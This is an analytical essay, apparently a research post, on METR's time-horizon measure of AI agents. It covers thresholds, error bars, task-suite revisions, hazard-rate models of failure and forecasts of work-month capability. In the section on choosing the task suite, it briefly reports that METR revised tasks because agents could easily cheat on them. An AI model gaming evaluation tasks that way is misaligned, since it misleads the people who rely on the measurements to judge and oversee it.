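| 167 hours | 7% | 2% |

The last two rows extend the curves well beyond the tasks that people attempted. The post puts people's success rate at about 3% for one month. The reconstructed curve gives 7% at 167 hours and 3–4% at 720 hours, so the post's "month" seems to be a calendar month.

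The proposal has a fair basis, since it is odd to require an agent to complete half of a set of month-long tasks before calling it "human-level" if skilled people complete few of them. But the crossing point is a poor threshold because it becomes unstable just when agents approach human performance. As the two slopes converge, the denominator approaches zero and the calculated crossing point rises sharply. Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour time horizon, and with a slope of 0.7 it would cross the baseliners' curve at about 10,000 hours, or five work-years. With a slope of 0.6, it would cross at more than 300 million hours. Nobody can measure slopes precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

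This instability also helps explain why the post found that the human-relative measure doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% measure doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The author fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and projected that models would overtake METR's baseliners at every task length by 2 September 2026. If better-motivated people would succeed on 80% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the date moves to 16 April 2027. The author warns that the evidence for this kind of curve is sensitive to which models are included.

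A more robust version would compare success rates at the threshold itself. An organisation could test whether an agent completes 40-hour tasks at least as often as professionals who have enough time and good reason to finish. This avoids having to find a crossing point, but people would still have to attempt 40-hour tasks.

### Choosing the task suite

METR has already changed its task suite once while still calling what it measures "time horizon". According to its announcement of Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or agents could easily cheat. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and METR then remeasured 14 models.

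| Model | 50% time horizon, original suite | 50% time horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | +11% |

If the threshold had been three hours, the revision would have moved GPT-5 across it. The revision mostly lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. This made the trend steeper, and the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of adding tasks without a rigid rule for selecting them.

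A few tasks can also decide one model's result. Opus 4.6's time horizon drops when the public tasks are removed, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at two of these, while Opus 4.5 had always failed at one and succeeded a quarter of the time at the other. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at making something run better or faster. Its time horizon would have been further above a work-day on a suite with more problems of this kind, and below a work-day on a suite with none.

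The software that runs the agent makes a smaller difference. When METR moved to a new evaluation system, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on the original tasks rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Much of this is chance variation between runs, though o3 did score significantly higher on the old system. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. A written threshold should therefore specify the version of the suite, the method of analysis, and whether earlier models will be reassessed after a revision.

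The suite must cover the kind of work the threshold is about, because time horizons can differ by orders of magnitude between fields.

### What the error bars cover

METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both a work-day and a work-week. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent pace and 25 months at the long-run pace.

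To calculate the interval, METR draws families of similar tasks at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The interval shows how much the answer might change with a different set of tasks of the same kind. METR treats the human times as exact in this calculation. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in them widens the intervals by only 14%, but that figure excludes the shared errors described above.

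The upper end of the interval is much further from the estimate than the lower end because the suite has few tasks long enough to show where a strong model begins to fail. In her Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra counts 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. The longest task is 30 hours, so any time horizon above that is extrapolated from the curve. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

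By a rough calculation, an agent that passes half of 19 tasks could have a true success rate on such tasks anywhere from about 28% to 72%. With a slope of 0.6, the estimated time horizon could then be off by a factor of nearly five in either direction. With 100 tasks, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%, and the factor to about two. METR gets tighter estimates from few long tasks by also using results on shorter ones, but those estimates depend on the curve having the right shape. Adding long tasks also helps. After METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

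Only five of those 31 long tasks had measured human times. The rest had estimates, largely because measuring is expensive. Timing one successful attempt at each of 100 work-week tasks would take at least 4,000 paid hours, or two work-years. For 100 work-month tasks, it would take more than eight work-years, and failed attempts would add to both totals. A suite that can test a work-month threshold will probably have to rely on estimates for most of its longest tasks.

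Comparisons between models are more certain than estimates of either model's time horizon, because a task suite that is too easy or too hard affects both models. METR can say with some confidence that Opus 4.6 is ahead of Opus 4.5 while remaining unsure whether either is past a work-day. But in its January note, METR sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

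### Where models stood in November 2026

METR addressed the ceiling in its update of 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new suite adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original. METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which models did worse.

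Faisal's report takes the work-week figure and the 3.6-month doubling time from The Information, which names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models at that level. Faisal gives no exact hours or confidence intervals, and notes that most human times in the new suite are estimates. "About a work-week" is therefore precise enough to describe the state of the field, but anyone deciding whether a particular model has passed 40 hours should use that model's confidence interval.

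A longer suite, with tasks well above 30 hours, can show where today's models begin to fail, but the human times remain uncertain and may become more so. Kinniment and colleagues say in the full title of their update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and one of its appendices covers diagnostics for time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian had recommended in October that people read time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially as suites grow to include longer tasks. Such plots can show, for example, whether success falls steadily as human time rises. If it does not, a single duration is a poor summary of what the model can do.

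The result also provides a check on expert forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. After Opus 4.6 appeared, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. A work-week in November is at the upper edge of her first range and well short of her second guess. Cotra understood the measure as well as anyone, but her first forecast was too low and her second apparently too high, largely because of a single model whose interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

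METR has not measured every model, so some may have longer time horizons than any it has published. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases. Before the November update, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as models without a time horizon figure. A company that uses METR's chart as its trigger needs a plan for models that METR has not tested.

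### When a work-month would follow

The next table counts from late November 2026. It includes starting points of 20 and 80 hours as well as 40, because METR's error bars have typically been a factor of two in each direction.

| True 50% time horizon in November 2026 | Doublings to a work-month | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 3.1 | 11 months (October 2027) | 21 months (September 2028) |
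| 40 hours | 2.1 | 7 months (mid-2027) | 14 months (early 2028) |
| 80 hours | 1.1 | 4 months (March 2027) | 7 months (mid-2027) |

These dates could be slightly late, because METR plots each time horizon against the model's release date, and a model may have been out for some time before METR published its figure. If the standard is 80% success and the gap is fivefold, the central dates move to March 2028 at the faster pace and mid-2029 at the slower one. The choice of success rate changes the forecast more than a twofold error in today's time horizon would.

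The faster pace is the better guide for the next year because recent models have consistently been ahead of the seven-month pace. On Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The November update's figure of 3.6 months, about 110 days, lies between the last two. Models would go from 40 hours to a work-month (167 hours) in six months at 89 days per doubling, and in about nine months at 131 days. METR's January note still gave 2030 as the date for a work-month, based on the long-run trend.

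Two models are not enough to estimate the pace. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to about 40 in November would be 1.7 doublings in nine months, slower than one doubling every 3.6 months. But if Opus 4.6's true time horizon was 5.3 hours, there were 2.9 doublings, and if it was 66 hours, there was no progress. The figures also come from different suites. A trend fitted to many models over several years is much more reliable, which is why METR trusts its doubling times more than any single time horizon.

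### A rule for judging crossings

A model has crossed the threshold if its whole 95% interval is above it, and has not crossed if the whole interval is below it. If the threshold is inside the interval, the result is undecided. A complete threshold might read: "The lower end of the 95% interval for the model's 50% time horizon is above 40 hours on version 1.1 of METR's suite, with human times from skilled professionals new to the project, averaged over successful attempts." An organisation could not use this threshold, however, because version 1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours. An organisation should also require a good number of tasks on both sides of the threshold, and measured human times for some of the longer ones.

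The table applies the rule to two models, using their results on Time Horizon 1.1. Two hours was the lower end of Anthropic's former checkpoint.

| Threshold | Claude Opus 4.5 (5.3 hours, interval 2.8 to 12) | Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours, interval 5.3 to 66) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Crossed | Crossed |
| Work-day | Undecided | Undecided |
| Work-week | Not crossed | Undecided |
| Work-month | Not crossed | Not crossed |

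A simpler rule that uses only the central estimate would put Opus 4.6 past a work-day. That verdict has about an 83% chance of being correct if each half of the model's interval follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. But "undecided" is more accurate, because METR found in its March note that most reasonable changes to the analysis lower recent 50% time horizons, and a reduction of one third would bring Opus 4.6 to eight hours.

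How to treat an undecided result depends on the threshold's purpose. For a label, it is sensible to wait until the lower end of the interval passes the threshold, because a premature claim misleads people and a late one does little harm. The same rule is dangerous for a safety trigger. It also rewards poor measurement, because a company with few long tasks will have wide intervals whose lower ends stay below the threshold long after its models have crossed it. A safety trigger should instead apply as soon as the upper end of the interval passes the threshold, because the company can then no longer show that the model is below it. A company that finds this too strict has a reason to pay for more tasks and better measurements of how long they take humans.

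If being late is nine times as bad for a company as being early, it can take a middle course by acting once the chance of a crossing exceeds 10%. By the same rough calculation as before, Opus 4.6 had about an 8% chance of being past a work-week, so the company could have narrowly justified waiting. Under an upper-end rule, it would have acted in February 2026, about nine months before METR's central figure reached a work-week.

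For a model with a central estimate of about 40 hours now, an interval of a factor of two each way would run from 20 to 80 hours, and one as wide as that of Opus 4.6 would run from 18 to 220. With either interval, the model has crossed a work-day, but it is unclear whether it has crossed a work-week. Only the narrower interval rules out a work-month. If intervals do narrow to a factor of two each way, models will qualify for the work-week label when the central estimate reaches 80 hours, around March 2027 at the recent pace. A company with a work-month trigger and the wider interval should already be acting on that trigger, because the model may have crossed it.

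## Testing whether longer tasks need a different kind of ability

A threshold at 40 or 167 hours would matter more if tasks beyond it required an ability that shorter tasks do not. Such a change should be visible in agents' success rates at each task length. Under METR's formula, success declines smoothly as tasks get longer, and an agent with a time horizon of eight hours and a typical slope completes about 20% of 40-hour tasks. If tasks longer than a day required something the agent could not do at all, it would complete almost none of them, and a graph of its results would show a step just after eight hours. A milder change would appear as a kink, where success starts to fall faster or more slowly.

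If longer tasks need a different kind of ability, success rates should drop sharply at some duration, and that duration should stay the same as agents improve. Frequent failure on long tasks is not enough evidence, because a smooth decline also leads to frequent failure. If the drop comes at one hour for weak agents and at ten hours for strong ones, it reflects the limits of those agents rather than a boundary in the work.

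### The shape of METR's results around a work-day

Nguyen and Fithian searched METR's results for departures from a smooth decline. Their method, item-response theory, comes from educational testing. Examiners use it to work out how hard each question is and how able each student is from the same set of answers. The main model has two equations:

log-odds of success = ability of the AI − β × difficulty of the task

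difficulty of the task = f(log of human time) + effect of its family + effect of the task itself

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so zero means an even chance. The family effect captures what similar tasks have in common, and the last term captures whatever else makes a task easier or harder than others of the same length. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's formula is equivalent to making f a straight line, while Nguyen and Fithian use a flexible, smooth curve that never goes down.

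A more flexible curve always fits existing data better, so they divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group using a curve fitted to the other four. The predictions were more accurate than those from a straight line on all 12 measures, although for most individual AI models the difference was within the margin of error.

The curve has one clear bend, the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Much of its gain in accuracy over the straight line comes from six models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two give almost the same predictions. The only break in METR's data is far below a work-day, at durations that nobody has proposed as a threshold. A new demand would make longer tasks harder, but across this stretch of almost four doublings they are hardly any harder. The bend may reflect METR's choice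 of tasks more than anything general about work of that length. In its March note, METR warns that the types of task that happen to be common at a certain length strongly influence its results.

The curve is close to a straight line near eight hours. This makes a large, gradual change at a work-day unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a sharp one. The curve has only four interior joints across almost 17 doublings of task length, from one second to 30 hours, so it would show a sudden step as a gentle slope. Errors in the human times would also blur a step. If 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length, as METR found, about a quarter of the tasks listed at 16 hours really take less than eight.

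The small number of long tasks also limits the test. When it released Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) counted 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If each task counts as a single pass or failure, an agent expected to pass half of them could pass anywhere from 32% to 68% by chance. One agent's results could therefore miss a sudden jump in difficulty at eight hours, even one as large as the effect of making every task two to three times longer. Testing more agents helps only a little, because they all attempt the same 31 tasks.

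Some of those tasks could also produce a misleading step. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually strong on the eight-hour machine-learning problems, which could create an upward step at a work-day because of the type of task rather than its length.

In its March note, METR also ran a second, rougher test. It fitted Opus 4.6's results with several curves that assume no particular shape, including a simple rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length. If there were a large step at a work-day, these curves should have predicted results on held-back tasks better than a smooth formula with the same slope for every model, but none did.

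No analysis of this suite can reach a 40-hour work-week, because its longest task takes 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian sketch a hypothetical curve that departs from the straight line after one day, and call this shape quite plausible. Fitting a straight line to longer tasks would miss it. Kinniment and colleagues now have a suite with much longer tasks, so someone could repeat the analysis past 40 hours.

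If difficulty stopped following human time above 40 hours, METR's chart could still rank models correctly, but "a work-month" would no longer describe what they can do. Nguyen and Fithian's model gives each AI an ability score with no units of time, and after rescaling, these scores match METR's published time horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR may in effect be measuring general ability at software tasks and expressing it in hours.

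### A constant chance of failure per hour

In the simplest account of why agents fail on long tasks, no duration is special. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing during each minute of human time in a task. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, then

success probability = 2^(−t/h)

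where t is the task's human time and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The time horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, except that the clock counts human working time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why an agent that can do a day's work cannot simply do it twice to produce two days' work.

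This pattern would appear if a task consisted of many steps, the agent had to get every one right, and it never recovered from a mistake. Longer tasks would then be harder only because they contain more steps. An agent could reach a work-month by making fewer errors, without any new ability, and halving its error rate would double its time horizon at every success rate.

If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's 80% time horizon should be 32% as long as its 50% time horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The model fits METR's human baseliners much less well. They succeeded on about half of tasks at 1.5 hours and on more than 20% at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard rate implies a success rate of 0.4%. Ord's article gives 6.25%, which understates the mismatch.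 People may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, or the human curve may combine results from people of different ability.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more general formula to METR's data:

success probability = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. When k is below 1, the hazard rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout the task, but k hardly changed, so their success declined with task length in much the same way. This is some evidence against models gaining a new ability as their time horizons lengthen, though the models were tested only on tasks of up to about a day.

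Hamilton's formula and METR's fit the data about equally well. They differ most for very short and very long tasks. Ord notes that the 99% time horizon is a twentieth as long under Hamilton's formula as under METR's, and the data do not show which one to believe.

### Whether the risk changes within a task

Ord concluded from Hamilton's result that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this does not follow, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that every task has its own constant hazard rate λ, and that these rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average chance of success on tasks of length t is then

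∫ h·e^(−λh) · e^(−λt) dλ = h/(h + t)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The result is METR's own formula with a slope of 1. At long durations, most of the remaining successes come from the easier tasks, so the average falls slowly even though the risk never changes within any single task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao shows that even a risk that rises throughout each task can produce the same curve.

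If each task has a constant hazard rate, passing a one-hour task twice should be as hard as passing a two-hour task once. When Zhao reanalysed METR's data, passing a task twice was typically as hard as passing a task about 1.6 times as long once, which suggests that difficulty grows faster than length. But the result depends on the choice of tasks. The factor was about 1.7 for only the tasks with measured human times, and almost exactly 2 for only those with estimated times.

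Difficulty could grow faster than length because agents make more mistakes late in a task, or because the whole task is harder from the start. Zhao tested the second possibility with a chain of small calculations. At each step, the model multiplied the previous result by one number and added another, taking both numbers from lists in the prompt. The 24-step chain was identical to the first half of the 48-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48. For gpt-oss-20b, another open model, the success rate on the first 48 steps was about 32 percentage points lower when the chain continued to 96.

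The models failed the same steps more often in the longer task. Further tests suggested that the longer lists of numbers in the prompt were the main cause for Qwen3-8B and accounted for about half of the effect for gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to roughly that of a short chain. Dividing a long project may help for the same reason, if someone can check the intermediate results.

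The experiment tested small models on arithmetic, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much task length affects frontier agents on 40-hour projects. But the experiment shows how longer tasks can become disproportionately hard without requiring a new ability. The agent needs the same skills under a heavier load, and that load can grow gradually, with no boundary at a day or a month.

### Ordinary occupations

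Outside software, length seems to matter much less. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, whose task lengths appear above, the researchers also gave each task example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the work scored the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 meant a manager could use the answer without edits. Models reached that standard 60% of the time.

A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points from that average, a slope of −0.27 in log-odds. The same analysis of Kwa and colleagues' data gave a slope of −1.08, four times as steep. METR's own curves for individual agents are steeper still. With a slope of 0.86 in METR's formula, a tenfold increase in length lowers an agent's success rate from 50% to about 12%. On these tasks, the same increase would lower it from 50% to 43%.

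The success rate fell in a nearly straight line as tasks lengthened from minutes to days, and the researchers found little evidence of abrupt changes. Task length had no statistically detectable effect on success in half of the 22 job types. Legal work had the lowest success rate, just under 50%, yet longer legal tasks were no harder for the models than short ones. In computing and mathematics the slope was −0.29, so the study's computing tasks do not reproduce the steep decline in METR's data.

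Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for the difference. Leaving out the shortest tasks in METR's suite, some of which take seconds, only changed its slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in people's estimates of task length would flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Mertens and colleagues think the type of task is more important, because METR's tasks, such as finding a bug, mostly have definite right answers.

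The format of the survey probably matters too. The researchers excluded work that involves files or repeated exchanges with other people, and they told models to answer in at most 700 words. A model could therefore count as completing a task that takes a person three weeks by writing a page or so of text. It did not have to keep track of weeks of earlier decisions, which is a part of long work that would be likely to need a different kind of ability. The study is good evidence that human time alone does little to make a written task hard for AI, but weak evidence about long projects.

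One comparison does suggest that longer tasks may need a separate ability. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as tasks got longer, while newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every length. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in combining smaller pieces of work, a skill that a larger model does not automatically have. If so, developers have been adding that training gradually, since the improvement in newer models has no visible boundary.

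With such a flat curve, a threshold in hours means very little. An improvement across all tasks that raised the success rate at a given length from 50% to 52% would double the 50% time horizon. An improvement of less than five percentage points would move the horizon from a work-day to a work-week. Mertens and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 2.7 months on these tasks, but they prefer to measure progress by success rates because a flat curve exaggerates changes in duration. An organisation that wants thresholds for general office work should also base them on success rates.

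### Learning that only the task provides

None of these studies includes tasks that take a person a month of original research, and some people expect such tasks to be different. Steven Byrnes based the lidar design example in his 2023 debate with Ngo on his own work on an unusual new type of lidar. After a month or two of puzzling over how to think about the device, he had many concepts specific to it and knew how they were related. If someone suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately list how it would help and hurt performance and start proposing ways around the problems, even if the question had never come up.

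Byrnes thinks the important ability is the learning he was doing in the weeks before such a question. He could not look up the concepts, because nobody had worked on a similar device. He also argued, using the example of the tinkerer, that a language model could not gain the same command of them by reading a description. On this view, agents can manage tasks of any length that resemble something on the internet, but once the work is new enough, they are limited by how well they can learn during the task.

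Byrnes also applied the argument to programming. He thought coding assistants succeed because most programming is close to something already published, so a person who had read every public codebase could do it without thinking very hard. Some unusual programs would still take that person weeks to work out, and he expected language models to fail at those. He would therefore measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes to train someone who has read the entire internet to do it. Ngo objected that people need no training for some things AI could not yet do, such as spending a month planning an event.

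Ngo also questioned the contrast between lidar design and summarising a very long book. He agreed that AI might soon write a passable summary, but said that an expert who spent a month on one would explore a rich set of connected ideas, which AI would not match until much later. Length is a fair proxy for the ability Byrnes has in mind if most month-long work, done well, involves building up concepts. But if much of that work consists of applying known methods for a long time, a one-week research problem could be harder than a one-month software project.

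Byrnes was writing about much less capable models than today's, and he claimed that language models would never do such research. His argument would work with a much weaker claim, such as that agents learn less efficiently during a task than people do. That would still make long, original work harder for agents than the time it takes people suggests, but an agent might compensate with extra attempts, better notes or further training on the project.

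If the argument is right, METR could see the time horizon plateau. Suppose half of all month-long tasks depended on this kind of learning and agents failed every one of them. Their success rate on month-long tasks could not exceed 50%, however good they became at the other half, so the 50% time horizon would stop growing at about a work-month. Newsroom America reports continued exponential progress in METR's November update, but this is little evidence for or against the argument yet, since the best models were only at about a work-week. A suite made up mainly of well-defined software tasks might also contain too few original problems to reveal a plateau.

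### Whether later doublings must be easier

Kokotajlo expects long tasks to become easier to reach. He takes AGI to mean a system that can do anything human professionals can do, at least as well and more cheaply, however long it takes them. Such a system has an infinite time horizon, because people aren't better than it at any task length. A time horizon that doubles at a steady pace never becomes infinite, so the doublings must speed up at some point if AGI is to arrive.

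METR calls this a good argument in its January note. A related intuition is that going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks takes more new skill than going from one-year to ten-year tasks. People who can manage a year-long project may already have nearly all the skills they need for a longer one.

The definition does not show where the speed-up begins. In 2023, Kokotajlo guessed that AI would be able to do nearly all intellectual tasks of up to 100 seconds in 2025, up to 2,000 seconds in 2026, and of any length in 2027. He thought that AIs very good at half-hour tasks would need only a little more training to generalise to much longer ones, and would also automate a large part of AI research. His turning point was about 33 minutes, far below a work-day. METR's measured time horizons passed that length in early 2025 without jumping towards infinity. METR's figures cover a much narrower range of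 tasks, so this does not refute his guess, but it does show that the argument gives no special support to a boundary at 40 hours (a work-week) or 167 hours (a work-month).

A second problem is that METR bases its time horizon on the tasks an agent completes, not on a comparison with people, so the number could keep doubling indefinitely. One participant in a later discussion with Kokotajlo added that METR estimates a task's length using only the people who succeeded at it. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's last theorem, but most mathematicians who tried failed. An agent that completed half of all tasks that take successful people ten years might well do better than any human. In that case, some finite time horizon already matches the best people, and the trend could reach it without speeding up.

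The same participant distinguished two reasons for expecting faster growth. Someone might know of a mechanism that makes later doublings easier, which would justify an earlier forecast. Or they might believe that AGI will arrive and infer that the trend must accelerate to allow it. The second reason adds no new evidence about when AGI will arrive, so it should not make anyone's forecast earlier.

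Even if later doublings are easier, measurements at the durations that matter here would barely show it. The next table starts from a time horizon of 40 hours, with an assumed 3.6 months for the first doubling.

| Reduction in time from each doubling to the next | 40 to 167 hours | 40 to 500 hours | 40 hours to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 months | 13 months | Never |
| 5% | 7.2 months | 12 months | 6 years |
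| 10% | 7.0 months | 11 months | 3 years |
| 20% | 6.6 months | 10 months | 18 months |

By 500 hours, the most extreme rows differ by three months. At this pace, a factor-of-two error in the measured time horizon equals 3.6 months of progress, which could hide that difference. Yet the values in the last column range from 18 months to never. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for the automated coder are sensitive in the same way, with dates from 2028 to 2050. METR warns in its January note that there is little data on the parameter responsible for this sensitivity.

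Past trends do not settle the matter either. METR compared several curves for models released from early 2019 to March 2025, and a steady exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Doubling times have since become shorter, as they would under an accelerating trend. But developers may have been improving models faster, with no change in how much harder each doubling is. The shorter doubling times may also be partly due to measurement error, since Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of long tasks could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

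A range of task lengths over which difficulty barely rises would have the same effect. If tasks of 200 to 2,000 hours turned out to be about equally hard, as tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are, a small improvement in ability could raise a model's time horizon from a work-month to a work-year.

### Predictions for tasks of 40 to 500 hours

The views lead to different predictions for an agent with a 50% time horizon of exactly 40 hours. The table extends four of the curves described above, using a slope of 0.86 for METR's formula and a k of 0.6 for Hamilton's.

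| Human time of the task | Constant hazard | Hamilton's formula | METR's formula | Slope from ordinary occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80 hours | 25% | 35% | 36% | 48% |
| 167 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% | 46% |
| 500 hours | 0.02% | 4% | 10% | 43% |

Thirty month-long tasks, at 167 hours each, would be enough to test the two most extreme predictions. The agent should complete about two of them if the hazard rate is constant and about 14 if the slope from ordinary occupations holds. Hamilton's formula and METR's give such similar predictions that telling them apart would take more than a thousand month-long tasks, or about a hundred 500-hour tasks.

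If Byrnes is right, the agent should do about as well as METR's formula predicts, or better, on long tasks that apply known methods, and much worse on those that require weeks of original learning. The average would hide this gap, which should widen as task length increases from 40 to 500 hours. To test this, researchers would need tasks of both kinds at each length. If the longest tasks were also the most original, researchers couldn't tell whether length or originality caused the failures.

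Kokotajlo's argument implies no firm prediction for this range, since the easier doublings could begin at 100 hours or at 10,000. If they begin here because making a long task longer adds little difficulty, success should fall more slowly with length than METR's formula predicts, and each new generation of models should gain more hours than the last. If they come from AI speeding up AI research, each model's success rate could still fall with task length as it does now, while new models move through this range faster.

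Recording progress at fixed points within each task would make all of these tests more informative. Zhao recommends such checkpoints for benchmarks that already run each task several times. In a 167-hour project, evaluators could check whether the agent's work is still sound at the points a person would reach after 8 and 40 hours, and compare the results with those from separate tasks with the same content. If agents did well up to a checkpoint and then failed at about the same point in many projects, that would be far better evidence of a boundary than a low success rate at the end.

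## What happened when models passed a work-day and a work-week

The central estimate of the best models' time horizon on METR's software tasks passed eight hours in February 2026 and reached about 40 hours by November, although the error bars make it uncertain when the models passed either mark. If agents become qualitatively different at a work-day or a work-week, some sign of it should have appeared during the year. Agents did finish some very large software projects, but too early to be evidence for a boundary at 40 hours. The pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, but this increase built up over many months. Models also still trailed people on tasks that call for judgement.

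### Software projects that would take people weeks or months

By early March, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into processor instructions), and had ported the game SimCity to a new platform in four days. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimates that such projects would take people many weeks or months. The software had faults but was better than most people had expected.

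The longest measured time horizon was then about 12 hours. If agents needed to pass 40 hours on METR's scale before they could carry out a project lasting weeks, these projects should have failed. Cotra attributes the mismatch to how precisely the work is specified. She thinks agents already had a time horizon of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, while METR's tasks leave more open. For example, the C language has a published standard, and an agent writing a C compiler can compare its compiler's output with that of existing ones to check whether each change was an improvement. Redwood Research's estimate of a month to several years for easily checked software tasks agrees with this.

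These projects show what agents can do at their best but give little evidence of how often they succeed, because people publicise a compiler that works and seldom the failed attempts. Establishing a 50% time horizon of several weeks would require counting the failures too.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The evidence for a large effect on research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

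The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
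| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for the lower result for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

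METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, that share is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's staff confidently rule out a faster rise in training compute as the cause, but they think other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

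Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The doubling is therefore the best available estimate from people with unusual access, while the share due to AI is closer to an informed guess.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached "tens of hours". The best public models were probably near 30 hours in October 2026, so the expectation looks right. But "tens of hours" is such a wide range that the forecast could be right whether or not anything special happens at 40 hours.

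Kwa and colleagues also expected the automation to make time horizons grow faster, but there is little sign of that yet. The recent doubling time of 3.6 months is longer than the one METR measured earlier for models released since 2024. Growth may speed up later, or Anthropic's acceleration may be hard to see in a trend that includes every developer.

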